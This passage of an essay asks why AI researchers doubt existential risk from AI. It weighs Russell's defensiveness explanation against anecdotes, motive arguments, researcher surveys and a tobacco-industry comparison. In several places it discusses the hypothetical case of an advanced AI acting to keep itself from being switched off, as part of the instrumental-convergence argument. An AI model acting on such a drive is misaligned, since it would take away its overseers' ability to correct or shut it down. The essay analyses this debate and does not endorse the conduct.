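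That weakens the story as evidence about motives. Russell told it to Wiblin to illustrate people's unwillingness to draw an obvious conclusion. Without the confession, it shows two people disagreeing about how easily a mistake can be corrected.

In fairness to Russell, he was speaking from memory in two live conversations. He had already shortened LeCun's claim in the thread itself, which suggests he misread it then rather than embellishing it later. Some of LeCun's other arguments were poor. LeCun asserted, with little support, that a machine built specially to stop a rogue superintelligence "will win every time" if it has similar computing power. He was also defending the record of the company that employed him.

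LeCun also complained that Russell was unfair. Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained to LeCun "in very simple terms" why a machine would protect itself, and LeCun thought Russell was calling him stupid. He wrote that he fully understood the argument but thought it was relevant only in a fantasy world where people smart enough to build superintelligent machines would give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He may have been too confident that people would choose sensible objectives and add safeguards, but he was right that someone can understand an argument and still reject it.

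Bengio, who spent much of the thread summarising each side for the other, suggested a different explanation. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, but Russell was not, because the remaining 0.1 percent might be the end of humanity. This is also a guess, but it accounts for the disagreement without accusing anyone, and both sides could accept its description of them.

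### Accusations in the other direction

Warnings about AI can also be explained by motive. People who warn about AI have careers, grants and audiences too, and AI companies have a reason to advertise how powerful their products are. The title of the AlgorithmWatch article on the tobacco strategy calls "existential risk" the AI industry's most successful strategy.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist, made a similar accusation in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), a post on his blog Pluralistic. He called worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He had just appeared on a panel with Bengio, who by then ran a project to build safe AI as a public good. Doctorow described Bengio as very smart and accomplished, and didn't accuse him of marketing anything. He also said that he recognised "kindred spirits" among some of the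 people who warn about AI, because he too fears a technology that nobody can control, the limited liability company. He calls it an artificial lifeform that has escaped its makers, and Russell, borrowing from Hillis, describes companies in almost the same way.

Doctorow published *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* that June. In an interview about the book, Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), he explained the money behind AI without casting anyone as a villain. Investors value a growing company far more highly than one that has stopped growing, so technology companies that have run out of new customers need a story about future growth. Yet he refused to call AI immoral on account of its investors' motives, and said that doing so would treat it as an extraordinary technology. The same caution should apply to judging AI's risk. A sales motive is a good reason to discount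 what a company says about the power of its product, but it doesn't show that the product is harmless. Doctorow dismisses the danger because he believes current methods will not lead to intelligence, and he would need to defend that belief no matter who profits from the opposite one.

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, have an obvious commercial stake in the risk being small, but they also give arguments that a reader can assess without knowing about that stake. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied to a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution and conclude that nobody can predict what goals a trained AI will have. The founders answered that evolution can adjust only an animal's genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial network and so gives engineers much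 closer control over the result. One commenter objected that engineers make all those adjustments through a few simple rules, which would easily fit into a genome.

Barnett and colleagues called Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than to science, because it deals in ultra-powerful beings that don't exist yet and makes no testable predictions. That is a harsh criticism of how the two men argue, but it doesn't accuse them of wanting money or attention, and they can answer it by producing a testable prediction. Nobody can do much to answer a charge of defensiveness, since denying it sounds defensive.

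Group loyalty can affect the worried side as well. Garfinkel recalled a period when many effective altruists, whose movement has put millions of dollars into AI safety, believed that the danger was very high and possibly close, and that every existing criticism of the arguments was weak. He later concluded that people had deferred to one another too much and that something had gone wrong with the group's reasoning, though he was unsure what. Others in the discussion remembered the period differently. If his memory is accurate, people who warned about AI were uniting to defend their views at about the time Russell noticed AI researchers doing the same.

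Russell himself has motives on both sides. He runs a research centre devoted to his own solution, so he gains if people accept that there is a problem. But he is also saying that the approach in his famous textbook is a mistake, and he told Pinker that he bears some responsibility for it because of how he and Norvig wrote the first three editions. Weighing these motives can't settle whether the risk is real.

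### What persuades researchers

There is little evidence on whether talk of motives hardens the two camps' positions. Some of it comes from the comments under the Mechanize essay. One reader thought there was "clearly some bad blood" and compared the essay to meat eaters attacking vegans out of irritation. Another blamed Yudkowsky's insults, such as a remark that people who expect human-level AI to take more than 30 years are no "smarter than a potted plant", and said it was hard to reply calmly to this sort of thing. These comments suggest that contempt provokes angry replies. Russell is much politer than Yudkowsky, but his sarcasm in the 2019 thread, where he asked Zador whether two and two no longer made four, was unlikely to win anyone over.

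The thread shows that even a good argument may achieve little. *Review of debate on instrumental convergence between LeCun*, written for an online forum on AI safety, judged that the participants had not significantly changed their minds. But they did narrow the dispute. Towards the end, in a reply to Russell, LeCun listed four things he thought they perhaps agreed on.

Garfinkel offers a more hopeful example among people already interested in the risk. He thought a 2018 post by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, which argued that AI would improve gradually, had changed many people's views. Another participant in the same discussion thought few people had changed their minds and that newcomers had brought different opinions.

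Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, reported more direct experience in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). He found academics increasingly open to the subject. They responded better to technical discussion than to alarm, and better when he explained the problem than when he tried to convince them. These are one person's impressions of the people he happened to meet, and some of the academics were probably being polite. Still, his experience is hard to reconcile with the claim that the profession reacts defensively whenever someone mentions the risk.

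The same year, Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, in which 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences read and rated several introductions to the risk. The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field to more philosophical ones. Group loyalty could explain this, but a preference for arguments they know how to check could explain it equally well. The sample is too small for the ranking of individual texts to mean much, and a researcher can like a text without being persuaded by it.

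Both pieces of work suggest that researchers will listen to a colleague who explains a technical problem without trying to frighten them. Neither tested what happens when the colleague adds that their doubts are a defensive reaction. That seems unlikely to help, but much like Russell's explanation, the claim that it has made researchers more stubborn is a guess about other people's psychology.

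## What is known about why AI researchers doubt the risk

Russell and his critics have argued mostly from anecdotes, but since 2016 several teams have asked AI researchers what they think. The results show how many researchers dismiss the risk, how well they know the argument for it, and whether people who work for AI companies are more dismissive than people who don't. None of the teams set out to measure defensiveness.

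### How common dismissal is

If most of the field were in denial, most researchers would put the risk at close to zero. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest attempt to check this, a survey by AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies the future of AI. In October 2023, the group wrote to everyone it could find who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, offering $50 for taking part. Replies came from 2,778 people, or 15 percent.

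They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to estimate the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent, and 58 percent of respondents answered 5 percent or more. The median was also 5 percent in 2016, the year the AI100 panel wrote its sentence about superhuman robots. A different team got a median of 2 percent in 2019, the year Russell published his book. Even 2 percent is much more risk than most people would accept from a new aircraft, so the typical researcher was never as sure of safety as the people on Russell's list.

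These numbers are rough, however, and depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues also gave each respondent one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The median answer was 5 percent when the question was about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power for humanity, and 10 percent when it was about people losing control of AI and this causing the same disaster. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of other unlikely events. A researcher who answers "5 percent" may mean only that the risk is small but real.

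The people who answered may also have been unusually worried. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of how the survey framed its questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, complaining of "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no mechanism specified. If many people with such views declined, the survey undercounts doubters.

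In response to the charge that worried people dominated the sample, Grace writes in *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that people who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everybody else. This is a good answer. By comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that really was self-selected, and its median answer to a similar question was around 50 percent. But Grace can't show what the 85 percent who never replied would have said.

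Grace and colleagues also asked about Russell's argument, which they summarised as the worry that a very advanced machine will carry out a request literally even when people meant something else. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, though 70 percent wanted society to prioritise safety research more than it did, up from 49 percent in 2016.

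Yet 55 percent also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can evidently dismiss the public's fears and still think the underlying problem is serious. Russell may have met many such researchers and mistaken their dismissal of public fears for their whole opinion.

A newer survey, conducted in the summer of 2024, appears to show much less concern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses replies from 4,260 researchers. When they were asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk. Another 4 percent named alignment or control, while malicious use, misuse and misinformation each drew around 10 percent. On a separate question, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced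 its risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a correction to a public debate that dwells on extinction. That is fair, but the question measured only what worries people most, so it doesn't show which risks they dismiss. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance could still name misinformation as their biggest worry because it is already happening. Only 1.4 percent said that nothing worried them.

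Their sample is also less reliable than its size suggests. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the replies they analysed came from about 4 percent of the people they invited. Both surveys are old by the standards of AI. Grace ran another in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon".

Together, the surveys suggest that doubters are a large minority. In 2023, 42 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, and some of them would still think the risk worth working on. Russell's explanation is consistent with this, because he aimed it at the people who insist there is nothing to worry about, but it can't account for what AI researchers in general believe.

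### Defensiveness or unfamiliarity

Russell also offered the main alternative to his explanation, telling 80,000 Hours that he suspected most researchers did not know the argument for AI risk. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, doubters should know less about the argument than other researchers do, and hearing it should change some of their minds, whereas it should make little difference if the main cause is defensiveness.

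Severin Field tested both predictions in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. One question was how well they knew instrumental convergence, the general idea behind Russell's point that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract gives the 21 percent as the share who had "heard of" it, which makes the ignorance look worse than it was.)

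Participants who knew less about the research also tended to be less worried. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise machines more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that some doubt comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the gap suggests. About a tenth of the participants were AI safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work and chose it because they were worried. Even with them included, the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. People can also grasp the idea without knowing its name. Half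 of the participants agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most of them barely knew the term.

Field also ran an experiment in which participants rated nine statements about AI risk, read a randomly assigned short passage, and rated the statements again. One passage was an essay by Russell, and another was a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Participants liked Russell's passage best, but none of the passages changed opinions by an amount that Field could distinguish from chance. Field suggests that people may be defensive and may also find it hard to revise a worldview. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result makes it less likely that a page of explanation is all doubters need.

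Interviews give a better idea of what doubters are thinking. In February and March 2022, Gates (2022) interviewed 86 researchers who had papers at two leading conferences, for 40 to 60 minutes each, and presented the case for the risk step by step. About 39 percent had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting machines to do what people want, and very few knew the arguments in any detail. Most had never thought about what AI might be like in 50 years, and Gates pointed out that their jobs don't reward them for doing so.

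Many of their objections would fit on Russell's list. Some researchers said that people could physically stop the machine, or that its designers could avoid telling it that it had an off switch. Others said that nothing with human-level intelligence could make something more intelligent. But some gave reasonable objections. They thought that engineers would test systems before relying on them, that deliberate misuse was the bigger danger, or that nobody could design safety measures for a machine before knowing what kind of machine it would be. Gates was "quite sympathetic" to this last objection from anyone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away.

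Gates also noticed that many researchers agreed a highly intelligent system might fail to do exactly what its designers intended, since they had seen smaller versions of this in their own work. They were much less willing to agree that such a system would have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Gates thought this was partly because the claim implied that AI might be very dangerous. Rejecting a step in an argument because of where it leads is motivated reasoning, so this observation favours Russell's explanation. However, the claim about switching off is also more speculative, and no system in 2022 behaved that way, so the researchers had an ordinary reason to hesitate.

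An audience member asked whether Gates had accounted for researchers' incentives to be optimistic about what AI can do. Gates had not, but had been surprised by how many researchers thought human-level AI would never come. If money were shaping their answers, one would expect them to promise more from AI.

In Grace's much larger sample, respondents who had thought a lot about the question also gave a higher median extinction risk, 9 percent against 5 percent for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues warn that worry may lead people to think about the question, rather than the other way round. So unfamiliarity is common and goes with doubt, but nobody has shown that correcting it would remove the doubt.

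### What Hinton and Bengio said about their own doubts

A few eminent researchers have gone from little concern to a great deal, and they can describe their earlier views firsthand. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He told Cade Metz, in *"The Godfather of A.I." Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (2023), that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. This was an honest and common mistake about timing.

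Hinton did admit to a rationalisation in the same interview, saying he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. But this excuse eases regret about having built something dangerous, so it works only for someone who already accepts the danger.

Bengio's account is closer to Russell's. He too had expected human-level AI to take decades, until ChatGPT changed his mind. But in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), a post on his website, he also described how hard it is for researchers, including himself, to accept that work they have always thought of as beneficial could do catastrophic harm. Unfamiliarity can't explain his difficulty, because he had summarised both sides of the argument in the 2019 Facebook thread. His post is probably the best testimony for Russell's explanation,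 because he was describing his own reaction and had no opponent to discredit.

This testimony is still one man's recollection. People who change their minds often judge their old opinions harshly, and "I didn't want to see it" makes a better story than "the evidence was thin". There is no matching testimony from people who still doubt the risk, and none should be expected, since people who thought their doubt was a defence would probably have stopped doubting. The timing also fits an ordinary change of mind. Both men became alarmed when the machines improved, but that improvement should have made the idea of the risk more threatening and a defensive person more stubborn.

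Researchers as a group did not follow them. Grace and colleagues found that between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 percent to 9 percent. If Russell's explanation is right, we would expect researchers to play down a danger as it comes closer. But the fall is only weak evidence for his explanation, because the researchers may have found ChatGPT reassuringly easy to control and the 2022 figure comes from a much smaller sample.

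### Testing the industry comparison

Tobacco research shows how to test whether financial ties are associated with doubt about a risk. For *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 reviews of the evidence and checked which authors had ties to the tobacco industry. Authors with ties concluded that passive smoking was not harmful in 29 of their 31 reviews, compared with 10 of 75 for authors without ties. Topic, year and peer review did not explain the gap. Neither did quality, which assessors rated without knowing who had written the reviews.

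The result shows a clear pattern that an outsider can check without guessing what anyone felt. But the money may not have changed anyone's opinion, because the industry could have picked authors who already agreed with it.

Nobody seems to have done the same for AI. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, whose work Tegmark had sent to Sirota, did part of this in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They found that more than half of the faculty they examined at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies, but they did not compare funded and unfunded researchers' views on extinction. That comparison would be difficult because so few senior people in AI have no ties at all. It would also have to count money on the other side, including the grants from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, that helped pay for Grace's survey.

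The best substitute is to compare researchers in companies with researchers in universities. If the tobacco pattern held, the company researchers would be far more dismissive. In Grace's survey, both groups gave a median extinction risk of 5 percent. Field's results, which are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), are mixed:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
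|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but less likely to accept the specific arguments that Russell attacks. They were also less hostile to safety work than any other group, including safety researchers. None of these small differences means much, because fewer than 20 people were from industry. The large gap is between safety researchers, whose careers depend on the risk being real, and everyone else.

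O'Donovan and colleagues found more support for Russell. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. Hardly any of them named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2 percent of researchers in universities and research organisations. But company researchers were also more likely to name hype (7 percent to 4 percent), and people protecting a product would not usually complain that others oversell it.

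All these comparisons are cruder than Barnes and Bero's, because a professor with a company grant counts as an academic. People in industry were also less likely to answer Grace's survey, so the most dismissive of them may be missing. A modest effect of money might not show up in these figures, but one as large as in the tobacco reviews probably would.

The heads of AI companies fit the tobacco comparison worst. In 1963, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed it was not. By contrast, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed the May 2023 statement, which begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

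In 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws on unfair business practices, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The lawyers can quote speeches to show what the companies knew, whereas lawyers suing tobacco companies relied heavily on leaked and subpoenaed documents.

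Defenders of the comparison can reply that a company may admit a danger and still fight the rules that would reduce it. Billy Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken parts of their AI law while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. The money at stake is large enough to be a temptation. According to Bove, analysts expected spending on AI infrastructure and equipment to pass $600 billion in 2026 in the United States alone.

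This reply preserves the charge that AI companies put profit before safety, but it gives up the tobacco comparison as an explanation for doubt about the risk. If a company can protect its business while admitting the danger, it doesn't need to persuade itself or anyone else that the danger is imaginary. Philip Morris, for example, acknowledged on its website in 1999 that smoking causes lung cancer, and it kept selling cigarettes.
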